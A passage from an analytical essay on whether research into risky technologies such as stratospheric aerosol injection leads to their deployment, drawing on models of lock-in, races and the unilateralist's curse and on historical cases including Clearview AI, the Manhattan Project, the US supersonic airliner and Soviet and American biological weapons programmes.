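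If people are allowed to refuse, increasing returns can prevent deployment. Suppose only A is available, and it is worth 10 to everyone plus 0.5 for each earlier adopter, while doing without it is worth 12. The first person refuses, which leaves the second with the same choice, so nobody adopts A. But if a government pays five people to adopt A, it is worth 12.5 to the sixth, and it spreads without further help. Demonstration projects can therefore give a technology the early adopters it needs to spread, which it would never have gained alone. If A harmed outsiders by more than its users gained from it, such a project would have started an unjustified deployment.

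A study that produces only knowledge doesn't add to those five adopters. It could raise the initial 10 by finding a better design, or lower it by finding a fault. Increasing returns are therefore a stronger argument against subsidised early use than against research.

Still, some feedbacks can begin before deployment. Costs may fall during research, and funders may prefer whichever design has made the most progress. However, many improvements come only with use. Arthur gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once engineers had experience of them in flight. Researchers can't learn from small experiments how the climate would respond to a technology like SAI, so research may make the delivery aircraft cheaper without resolving the largest uncertainties.

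Standards usually matter most once they have many users. The economic-history article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it. Researchers also benefit from doing things the same way, because they can compare their results. If most climate modellers simulate sulphur dioxide, a newcomer has good reason to do the same, and other particles remain poorly understood. This could lead governments to choose sulphur dioxide over a better material, but it gives them little reason to deploy SAI in the first place.

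Shared expectations can help a technology before it has any users. Arthur noted that when people care about what others will choose in future, a belief about which technology will prevail can be self-fulfilling, even if it is "founded on very little". Funders may back the expected winner, and researchers may train to work on it.

A plan can become difficult to reconsider before anyone formally approves it. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) examines a case from outside high-risk technology, the Betuweroute, a 160-kilometre freight railway from Rotterdam towards Germany. The Dutch government included the line in a transport plan in 1990 and agreed with Germany on the connection, without ever fully considering alternatives such as expanding inland shipping. Parliament approved the line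 in 1994. A later review did not change the outcome, and the government decided to build in 1996.

Cantarelli and colleagues conclude that the "real decision to build" came well before the formal one. Their evidence is suggestive, but they inferred lock-in from signs such as early agreements and neglected alternatives. A government that thought the railway was a good idea might have left many of the same signs. To tell whether it was locked in, it would help to know whether the government would have stopped if the review had found strong reasons to.

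Rose Cairns (2014), in *Climate geoengineering*, reviewed what research on lock-in could contribute to the debate about altering the climate. The feedbacks in that literature range from physical infrastructure to the ways people discuss a technology. Some concerns she covers, such as the scale of the equipment and the danger of stopping suddenly, would arise mainly after deployment. But she also reports suggestions that the field already showed signs of "cognitive lock-in", in which the way people first frame a problem shapes how they approach it later.

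For instance, if early reports presented SAI as a cheap way to lower the global temperature, later researchers might compare designs by cost per degree of cooling and pay little attention to who would control them. Governments could then lack evidence that might have counted against deployment. This is one way a process could become insensitive to reasons in Andow's sense. It also illustrates Tang's point that lock-in can occur without a slide into deployment, since researchers could be stuck with a narrow set of questions even if governments never used SAI.

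Cairns's evidence for cognitive lock-in is tentative, and she notes that scholars still criticise the concepts of path dependence and lock-in. People can also revise a framing more easily than they can replace a power station. Jamieson was writing about the ethics of altering the climate in 1996, so critics of a purely technical approach have had a long time to make their case. Shared expectations can also work against deployment. If most scientists believed that no government would ever use SAI, few would build careers around it and few funders would pay for the work, which would make the belief more likely to come true.

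## Rivals, and the case of nuclear weapons

A government that would otherwise not deploy a technology may do so because it expects a rival to. Rivalry can turn research into deployment in two ways. In a race, each side accepts more risk than it would alone, for fear of coming second. In diffusion, one group's results allow another to deploy a technology that the first would not have deployed.

### Races

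*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, though the model applies to any race with a large prize for finishing first. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's technology works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others, ranging from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

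Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and all choose the same level of safety, *s*. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, becomes *ε*/*µ* more likely to win, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it also becomes *ε* more likely to cause a disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain outweighs the added risk until safety has fallen to *µ*/*en*, so the teams settle at that level. A team with no rivals would take every precaution, because it would gain nothing by cutting safety.

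If *µ* is 1, the largest possible difference in capability matters as much as dropping every precaution. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

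The model is too simple for these figures to be forecasts, but the pattern is informative. Disaster is more likely when teams are more hostile to each other and, here, when there are more of them. It is also more likely when teams know each other's capabilities, because a leading team that can see a rival close behind takes only as much care as its lead allows.

Armstrong and colleagues' teams can't drop out or watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, let two firms do both. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. A more advanced technology earns more, partly at the other firm's expense, but each advance by the leader risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever. Suppose another year's work would raise a firm's future profits by 8% and carries a 5% risk of disaster. The firm will carry on whatever its rival does. Once the risk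 reaches 10%, each firm would rather stop, provided the other does too. (The heads of two AI companies, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause on that condition.)

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the gain, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. If they find out too slowly, they may keep racing until there is a disaster, and if they also have too little trust in each other's rationality, they always will.

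Information seems to have opposite effects in the two models because they consider different kinds of information. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind is tempted to take fewer precautions, whereas a firm that knows its rival has stopped can safely stop too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even the second kind of information can be counterproductive when trust is moderate, because each firm may wait for the other to stop first.

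Human participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) were also more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and their general appetite for risk did not explain these choices.

The models and the experiment all begin with a race already under way. They explain why rivals might deploy a technology that a single developer would hold back, but not whether research starts the race. Whether it does depends on what rivals can see of the research and what they fear it is for.

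### Diffusion and the unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten groups could each deploy a harmful technology alone, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is beneficial. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 to the power of ten, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. In the paper's model, every group cares only about the common good and none is biased towards action, but the most optimistic one decides for everybody. In one example, twenty countries could each cool the planet with sulphate particles, and one does so even though the other nineteen decide against it.

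The 65% figure holds only if the groups make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same climate model, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance would be closer to 10%. Groups can also allow for the curse. A group that sees nine competent others holding back has a reason to doubt its own judgement, and Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each group should demand a larger expected benefit as the number of groups rises. The blog post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people wrongly treat the curse as afflicting any set of independent agents, however they reason. Agreeing to follow a majority vote would also greatly reduce the risk, since the chance that six or more of the ten groups would be wrong is about 1 in 7,000.

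Vetoes create the opposite problem. If any one of ten governments can block a beneficial experiment, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it, there is a 65% chance at least one will block it.

Research can make mistakes rarer, but it can also increase the number of groups able to act. Suppose that without research only two groups could deploy the technology, each with a 20% chance of misjudging it. The chance that at least one misjudges it is 36%. If published research halves each group's chance of a mistake but lets ten groups deploy, the chance of at least one mistake rises to 65%. To keep it at 36%, research would have to cut each group's chance to about 4%. Researchers can therefore publish a technology's dangers with less worry than a cheaper way of building it.

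### Face search

Google's experience with face search, which identifies strangers from photographs, suggests that one company's restraint may achieve little. In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, said making a database of faces would be "crossing the creepy line" and that Google was unlikely to do it. But he added, "Some company, by the way, is going to cross that line" (Newser, *Google*, 2011). According to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*, he told a conference later that month that Google had built face recognition and withheld it. He told another audience that the system had a 50% chance of identifying somebody from a front-on shot if at least 13 pictures of them were online, according to the Star Tribune. Facebook had its own projects by 2010 but could wait for another company to break through, according to SiliconANGLE's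 2023 review of a book by the journalist Kashmir Hill.

Clearview AI, the start-up that broke through, copied billions of photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them. Hill, who exposed the company in 2020, told Hendrix (2023) in *Your Face Belongs to Us* that it first approached hotels, property companies and billionaires. A security executive who had worked for the New York police then introduced it to his former colleagues. Free trials spread the app from one police force to another, years before Clearview submitted its algorithm to the US standards agency for testing.

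Clearview was still expanding in 2026. Its database held more than 60 billion images when US Customs and Border Protection arranged to buy access for its intelligence division, according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* lists a $9.2 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) from September 2025. Four members of Congress have introduced a bill to stop both agencies from using face recognition. Kimery's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (2026) describes a tool that could also research a person's background and associates.

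Larger companies have also returned to the idea. Meta put face-recognition code for its smart glasses into a phone app in January 2026 and removed it in June, a day after *WIRED* reported it (Constantin 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). The feature did not appear to be switched on, and Meta said it was only exploring the technology (Horne 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*).

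Google's unreleased system probably did little to help Clearview. Face recognition improved everywhere as people posted and tagged photographs that researchers could use for training, so Schmidt's prediction might well have come true even if Google had never built anything. Google's decision to hold back mainly affected which company sold face search first, and perhaps when it went on sale.

Laws have limited where Clearview operates and who can use it. Privacy regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia found that the company had acted illegally, and by 2023 it had stopped doing business in Europe, although it hadn't paid the fines. It also settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing not to sell its face database to private companies or individuals. In October 2026 it was still contesting a British fine and arguing that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview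 AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build the atomic bomb began with fear of a rival. Chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler worried that Germany would make a bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt of the danger.

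Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had realised that same year that a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he resolved to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out and Germany seemed likely to be working on a bomb. They say he unilaterally triggered Britain's project by confiding in colleagues. This probably gives him too much credit, since a 1940 memorandum by two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, did more to persuade the British government. Rotblat joined the American laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944.

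Germany had by then decided against a full-scale bomb project, but the Allies didn't know. In November 1944 an American intelligence team reached Strasbourg and found papers showing that German research was still at an early stage. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's chief scientist, later recalled telling an officer that the United States would not need to use its bomb now. The officer answered that if the United States had such a weapon, it was going to use it.

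Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because the German threat, his only reason for being there, had gone. No other scientist is known to have resigned for that reason, and security officials told him not to explain his departure to his colleagues. When he later asked some of them why they had stayed, the most common answer was that they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers.

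American leaders had never reserved the bomb for Germany. In May 1943 the project's overseers discussed dropping the first one on the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use it against Japan "after mature consideration".

In the spring of 1945, a committee of officers and scientists looked for large Japanese cities that earlier bombing had left mostly intact, where the new weapon's effects would be easy to see. Kyoto was among its first choices, but Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, ruled it out because of its cultural importance. Nagasaki joined the list in July. Stimson also chaired the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and advisers. On 1 June, it recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, on a war factory surrounded by workers' houses.

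On 11 June a group of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, proposed instead demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many countries, in a desert or on a barren island. The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and ruin the chance of international control. Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* recounts that Szilard, a member of the group, had been urging politicians to hold a demonstration for the same reason. On 16 June four scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

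In July the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists. Only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective militarily, while 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Szilard and 69 others signed a petition dated 17 July, the day after the first test. It asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. The petition did not reach him before the attack.

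Under an order of 25 July, the air force was to drop the first bomb as soon after 3 August as the weather allowed, and more bombs as they became ready. It dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki three days later, with no further decision from Truman. On 10 August he ordered that no third bomb be dropped without his approval.

### Momentum or the wish to end a war

Several parts of this history fit the idea of institutional momentum. The project continued after losing its original justification. Many scientists stayed because they were curious or worried about their careers. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, asked him in May 1945 how Congress could be persuaded to fund atomic research if there was nothing to show for the $2 billion already spent. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later described Truman's role as "a decision not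 to upset the existing plans".

But Truman and his advisers also wanted to end the war and thought the bomb might do it. They were planning to invade Japan in November. American aircraft had burned much of Tokyo in a single night in March, killing perhaps 100,000 people, and then burned dozens of other cities. Leaders who had accepted these raids needed no further pressure to accept using the atomic bomb.

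The war explains the bombing better than the money spent on the project does. Truman would probably still have used the bomb if it had cost $20 million instead of $2 billion. If Japan had surrendered in June, the laboratories would probably have finished and tested the bomb, but Truman would not have dropped it on a city. Momentum is a better explanation for why so few scientists reconsidered their work after Germany dropped out, although Japan was still fighting and some officials already had the Soviet Union in mind.

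Momentum may also have limited how seriously officials considered the alternatives. The Interim Committee discussed a demonstration mainly over lunch, and the scientists who objected had no direct access to the president. In Andow's terms, the process may not have been sensitive enough to reasons against deployment. But it did respond to some, since Stimson saved Kyoto and Truman stopped the third bomb. Historians still disagree about whether Japan would have surrendered soon anyway, and therefore about whether the bombing was justified.

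The project's fame may also make its outcome seem more inevitable than it was. *Narrative and nuclear weapons politics* argues that people retell it as a creation story, and such stories tend to leave out the points at which somebody could have stopped.

### Races against nobody

Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* draws a different warning from the same events. Szilard and his colleagues believed they were racing Germany, but Germany had decided against a bomb project in 1942. In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, and many others believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but the Soviet leadership had decided in 1958 against a large build-up. Ellsberg recalled learning in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty. Belfield argues that the main effect of both American efforts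 was to speed up dangerous developments unilaterally.

Belfield accepts that the early decisions were defensible given what people knew at the time. He offers the two cases as warnings, not as evidence of how often people wrongly believe they are in a race. Intelligence agencies can also miss real competitors, but armed services and weapons laboratories can win funding by exaggerating a rival's progress.

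Believing that a rival is racing is enough to start or sustain a race. More than two years passed between Germany's decision and the discovery in Strasbourg, and this kind of delay keeps both firms going in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But in their model, a firm has no reason to continue past the danger point once it knows its rival has stopped. The Americans continued after the news arrived, so fear of Germany could no longer have been driving them.

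### Why the arsenals stayed

Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the bomb to examine how existentially dangerous technologies get adopted and then locked in. In 1945 many scientists and some politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, or even a world government. But people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity as a whole. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around nuclear weapons, and giving them up had become difficult. Rendall sees this as a case of Collingridge's dilemma.

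His other explanation is that nuclear weapons appear to make major wars rarer but the eventual war far worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of nuclear war is 0.5% a year. A president who serves for eight years faces a total risk of about 4%, which makes it easy to leave the problem to a successor. Over a century, the risk is 39%. People alive now get most of the benefit of deterrence but pass much of the expected harm to later generations, who will face the same choice. Surveys suggest that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could well kill them, but few call it one of their country's biggest problems. It seems distant, and they don't think they can do anything about it.

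This argument does not depend on a sunk-cost effect or a lobby, but it does depend on the belief that deterrence prevents wars, which is hard to test. The lock-in is also incomplete, since the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. The lock-in began after governments had built and used the weapons, so it is much better evidence of how hard deployment can be to reverse than of whether research leads to deployment.

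### If someone will build it anyway

People who work on dangerous technologies often say that somebody else would build them anyway. If so, refusing to do the research changes only the timing. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* discusses a general version of this claim, Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. According to the conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless science and technology effectively come to a halt. Sandberg adds that technical abilities have tended to become easier to acquire and more widespread, and that none of the bans he reviewed was completely effective.

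The objection would greatly weaken the case against research, because the chance of unjustified deployment would already be high without the research. But it would also weaken part of the case for research, because discovering that a technology is bad wouldn't prevent its use, although it might make that use less harmful.

The conjecture is only about what people will be able to do, and they may choose not to do it. Many countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them, South Africa dismantled the ones it had made, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. The conjecture also gives no date for when a technology will be developed. Charles Babbage envisaged a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Sandberg notes that engineers could probably have built it with the precision available at the time, but most of it was not completed until 1991.

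A delay can matter a great deal. If the Manhattan Project had started a year later, the war would probably have ended before the first bomb was ready, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki might have escaped nuclear attack. But the first use might then have come in a later war in which both sides had the bomb. Where a technology creates a steady risk for as long as it exists, as in Rendall's account of nuclear weapons, each year of delay avoids a year of that risk.

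The order in which technologies arrive matters too. Sandberg suggests that if people had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, they could have prevented the massive pandemics that followed in the Americas. He recommends speeding up technologies that reduce risks relative to those that increase them, which he calls differential technology development. The missile gap is an example of the wrong order, because the United States spent years racing to catch up before reconnaissance satellites helped to disprove the gap in 1961.

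It also matters who "somebody else" is, and whether that group could or would have acted without help. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, copied the design of the American bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed that design to Soviet intelligence, and historians generally think that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Stalin had approved a small project during the war, but made it a top priority only after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually, but the American programme gave it a design and a reason to hurry. If ten groups each develop a technology because they expect one of the others to, the technology can get built even though none of them would have developed it without that expectation.

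The strength of the objection depends on the technology. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when the decision rests at a single point. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply out of sight and have strong incentives to. Clearview needed software, public photographs and willing customers, so another company would probably have sold face search if Clearview hadn't. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes a large industrial effort to produce, and governments have used this difficulty to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small.

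## Programmes that were stopped

Many technologies are never used, even after years of expensive development. The number depends on the field and on what counts as abandoning a technology. Some of the best records of abandoned projects come from drug companies and the US military.

### Drugs and weapons

*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) pooled 32 publications on drugs that companies had tested in people since 1963. About 91% of the candidates that entered trials in the 2010s never reached the market. The figure was almost the same in the 1960s, and dipped to about 80% in the 1970s and 1980s. Some of the researchers belong to organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, so they may have an interest in showing that current methods work badly. But an industry analysis cited in *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology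 Models* similarly found that 9.6% of candidates won approval between 2006 and 2015.

About 77% of the failures had biological causes, mainly that the drug didn't work or wasn't safe. The rest had commercial, strategic or undisclosed causes. Out of 100 candidates, roughly 70 fail for biological reasons, companies drop another 21 for other reasons, and 9 reach the market. Companies therefore abandon about 21 of the 30 candidates with no reported biological fault. This arithmetic is rough, because it combines averages from different sets of drugs, and companies probably dropped some of the 21 before finding out whether they worked.

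American weapons programmes are much more likely to survive. *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process and Funding* (McNicol, Burns and Wu, 2015) counts 278 major programmes that passed the Pentagon's checkpoint for full-scale development between 1970 and 2007. By the end of 2012 the government had cancelled 53 of them, or 19%. Half of those cancellations came within 4.3 years of the checkpoint. Only one of the 53, a transport plane, had reached full-rate production, and its 21 finished aircraft went straight into storage.

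Rising costs made cancellation only somewhat more likely. Among programmes with usable cost data, the government cancelled 20% of those whose unit cost had grown by at least half, and 12% of the others. More than half of the cancelled programmes had no such data, so the real gap could be larger. The defence budget mattered more. In the 12 years when funding was falling sharply, the government cancelled an average of 2.75 major programmes a year, compared with about 0.65 in the other 31 years.

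A panel led by Gilbert Decker and Louis Wagner reviewed the Army's record in 2010. Its report, the U.S. Army's *Army Strong* (2011), counts 22 major programmes that the Army ended before completion between 1990 and 2010. From 2004 on, programmes that the Army later cancelled took up a third to two fifths of its development budget. McNicol and colleagues found only 14 Army cancellations over a period twice as long, probably in part because they left out programmes that ended before full-scale development and counted joint programmes separately.

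Billions of dollars in sunk costs evidently don't guarantee a programme's survival. The panel blamed the cancellations mostly on over-optimistic budgets, immature technology and requirements that kept growing. In a few cases the threat had changed. The panel did not list danger to outsiders among the common causes.

### Technologies that work

Like Callies's counterexamples, these rates don't show how often people abandon a technology that works but is dangerous. Regulators would have refused most of the failed drugs anyway, and many of the cancelled weapons were too expensive or not yet working.

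Suppose, as an extreme case, that 90 out of 100 technologies don't work and are abandoned. The other ten work, and governments deploy them all, even though five are too dangerous to use. The abandonment rate is 90%, but every dangerous technology that works is deployed. Most drugs are abandoned because they don't work. SAI is unlikely to be abandoned for that reason, because volcanic eruptions have already cooled the planet by putting particles in the stratosphere.

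Individual programmes provide more evidence of why people stopped. The Soviet biological weapons programme should be considered alongside the American one because it grew when the American programme ended.

| | Spending | Who wanted it | What ended it | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supersonic airliner | About $1.1 billion, including the cost of stopping | Boeing, aviation officials, the Air Force, two senators | Congress, after a public campaign | Not so far, but companies are developing new designs |
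| US nuclear-powered aircraft | $1.04 billion | The Air Force, contractors | President Kennedy, because success was remote | Not as an aircraft |
| South African nuclear weapons | Roughly 700–800 million rand | Political leaders, the state arms company | President de Klerk, as the country's situation changed | No |
| US biological weapons | Hundreds of millions of dollars | The Army, the Joint Chiefs of Staff | President Nixon, after a review | No |
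| Soviet biological weapons | Unknown | The military, some leading biologists | President Yeltsin, officially, in 1992 | Disputed |

### The supersonic airliner

In 1963 the United States set out to build an airliner faster than Concorde. When Kennedy asked Congress for the money, he said that unsolvable technical problems, poor economics or excessive public disturbance from sonic booms could justify redirecting or ending the project. *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) argues that all three problems had materialised by 1969.

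Boeing had won the contract with a design whose wings swung back in flight, but the machinery proved too heavy. The replacement design weighed more than twice Kennedy's limit. While accelerating, it would have produced a stronger boom than the one compared to "close range thunder" in his proposal. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the project, had tested weaker booms on Oklahoma City in 1964, eight times a day for five months. Only 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. An official told the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

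Nixon commissioned two reviews when he took office. In one, panels of senior officials were highly critical of the project, and in the other, outside experts recommended ending government support. Nixon continued the project anyway, saying he wanted the country to go on leading the world in air transport. His administration tried to keep both reports confidential. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had advised against the project but then defended it, telling a congressman, "I am a soldier."

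The government had asked for the evidence, received it and carried on, which is a clear example of the insensitivity that worries Andow. Primack and von Hippel blame an informal alliance between the FAA, Boeing and the two senators from Boeing's home state, who, as committee chairs, could reward or punish their colleagues.

People outside the government turned the project into a national issue. William Shurcliff, a physicist, co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it in his spare time, sending newsletters to some 4,000 members. Some insiders helped. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had led the outside review, testified that one of these aircraft would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. Russell Train, a senior environmental official, warned that the exhaust from a large fleet might damage the ozone layer.

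The US Senate easily approved money for a supersonic airliner in 1969 but voted it down in December 1970. In March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 to end funding and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46, according to American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde*. The project had cost $860 million by then, and *Supersonic flight*, a newspaper article from the time, gave an expected total of $1.1 billion once the government had settled its contracts.

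American Heritage suggests that the supersonic transport project might have survived if more money and jobs had been at stake. If so, the years Boeing lost on its swing-wing design gave the opposition time to organise. The House vote was close, but opposition hardened afterwards. When the administration tried to revive the project in May, the Senate refused by 58 to 37, as The Press reported in *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971).

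Boeing later worked on another supersonic airliner with government money and gave up because tickets would have cost too much. The FAA banned supersonic flights over the United States in the 1970s, but in June 2026 it proposed a noise standard that would allow them (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming*, 2026). The new aircraft are supposed to fly without an audible boom. If they do, engineers will have dealt with one of the main objections of 1971, though not with the cost or the fuel consumption.

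### The nuclear-powered aircraft

Work on the nuclear-powered bomber that Herbert York considered unnecessary lasted 15 years. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported in 1963 that the programme had cost $1,040 million and had not produced a prototype. Its aims kept shifting between general research and a rush to build a weapon. Temporary groups reviewed it after brief visits to the contractors, and few members of one group served on the next.

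The US nuclear aircraft programme continued after an early attempt to restrain it. According to Arnold Air Force Base's *Manned Nuclear Aircraft Program*, the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, cancelled its experimental flights in 1953. In late 1958, *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union had flown an atomic-powered bomber. The report was false, but *The US Air Force's Bid to Develop Nuclear-Powered Aircraft* says it helped raise the programme's budget for a while.

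Kennedy ended the US nuclear-powered aircraft programme in March 1961. He had told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect, and that the first experimental flight would cost at least another billion dollars. Long-range missiles had also made a new bomber less attractive. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* records "howls of consternation" from manufacturers.

Institutional momentum may well have kept the programme going longer than it deserved, as it did with the weaker cancer drugs. But because the engineers never produced a useful aircraft, we can't tell from this case whether anyone would have given up a useful one because a crash might scatter radioactive material. A related idea has reappeared in Russia, which said in October 2025 that it had flown a nuclear-powered cruise missile over a long distance.

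### South Africa's bombs

South Africa, one of Callies's examples, gave up weapons that almost certainly worked. It never tested one in a full nuclear explosion, but the weapons had a simple design of the same general type as the Hiroshima bomb, which the United States had also dropped without testing first.

The beginning of this programme fits the slippery-slope argument well. In 1971 the government approved research into nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. Within a few years it was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, and by the end of the decade it had adopted a strategy of nuclear deterrence. It completed six bombs and began a seventh. Leaders intended to reveal the bombs to Western governments if the country came under serious threat, in the hope of getting help.

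F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989 and within six months ordered the programme's end. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the bombs were an obstacle to better relations with other countries. Many analysts think the white government also didn't want to leave the bombs to its successor. Technicians had dismantled them by mid-1991, and de Klerk told the public about them in 1993.

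South Africa could stop its nuclear weapons programme more easily than the United States or the Soviet Union could have. Its programme was small and secret, so few companies and voters had an interest in it, and the armed forces had not built their plans around it. Even so, South Africa is the only country to have made its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It kept the highly enriched uranium, however, so it could build them again more quickly than a country starting from nothing.

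De Klerk gave up the weapons for reasons that had little to do with their danger to the world. A government that felt more threatened, or expected to stay in power, might have kept them.

### Biological weapons in two countries

Biological weapons offer the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union had both worked on them for decades, and both had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Large American trials in the Pacific had suggested that germs released from aircraft could infect people over huge areas, so the technology was not failing.

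Nixon ordered a review of chemical and biological weapons in 1969. The public was already uneasy. The year before, thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep a biological capability. Other officials and scientific advisers, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, argued that the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that developing them would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

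In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited the US programme to defensive research. The military destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. Part of the main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer research centre that kept some of the staff and buildings.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading molecular biologist, helped persuade Leonid Brezhnev's government that genetic engineering had military uses. Soviet biology had suffered badly from political interference under Stalin, and weapons work offered it money and protection. A supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, ran many of the new laboratories, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and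 killed more than 60 people. The programme continued until the Soviet Union collapsed, and Boris Yeltsin officially ended it in 1992. The US government maintains that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

Both countries had done the research, so research alone can't explain why the United States stopped its programme and the Soviet Union expanded its own. Jamieson's interest group is probably a better explanation. Soviet biologists could promise their leaders a new kind of weapon, and no newspaper or parliament could question them. In the United States, the military had to defend its programme against scientists who knew the subject and had access to the White House.

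The comparison has obvious weaknesses. The two countries differed in many ways besides their biological laboratories, and genetic engineering arrived just after the Americans had stopped, so they never had to turn down the weapons that attracted Ovchinnikov. The decisions were also not independent. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Part of the Soviet expansion may therefore have been another race without a real competitor. The Soviet Union is not known to have used the weapons it produced in a war.

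Secrecy shielded the Soviet programme from critics, but in South Africa it meant that de Klerk had no public lobby to overcome. The number of powerful people who would lose by stopping a programme may predict whether it survives better than secrecy does.

Programmes also seem easier to stop when the leader is new. Kennedy had been president for two months when he cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft, Nixon for ten when he renounced biological weapons, and de Klerk for less than six when he decided to give up South Africa's nuclear weapons. This fits Guenzel and Liu's evidence that personal responsibility makes executives persist. But Nixon was also new in September 1969, when he continued the supersonic airliner programme against his own experts' advice.

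### Resisting valuable technologies

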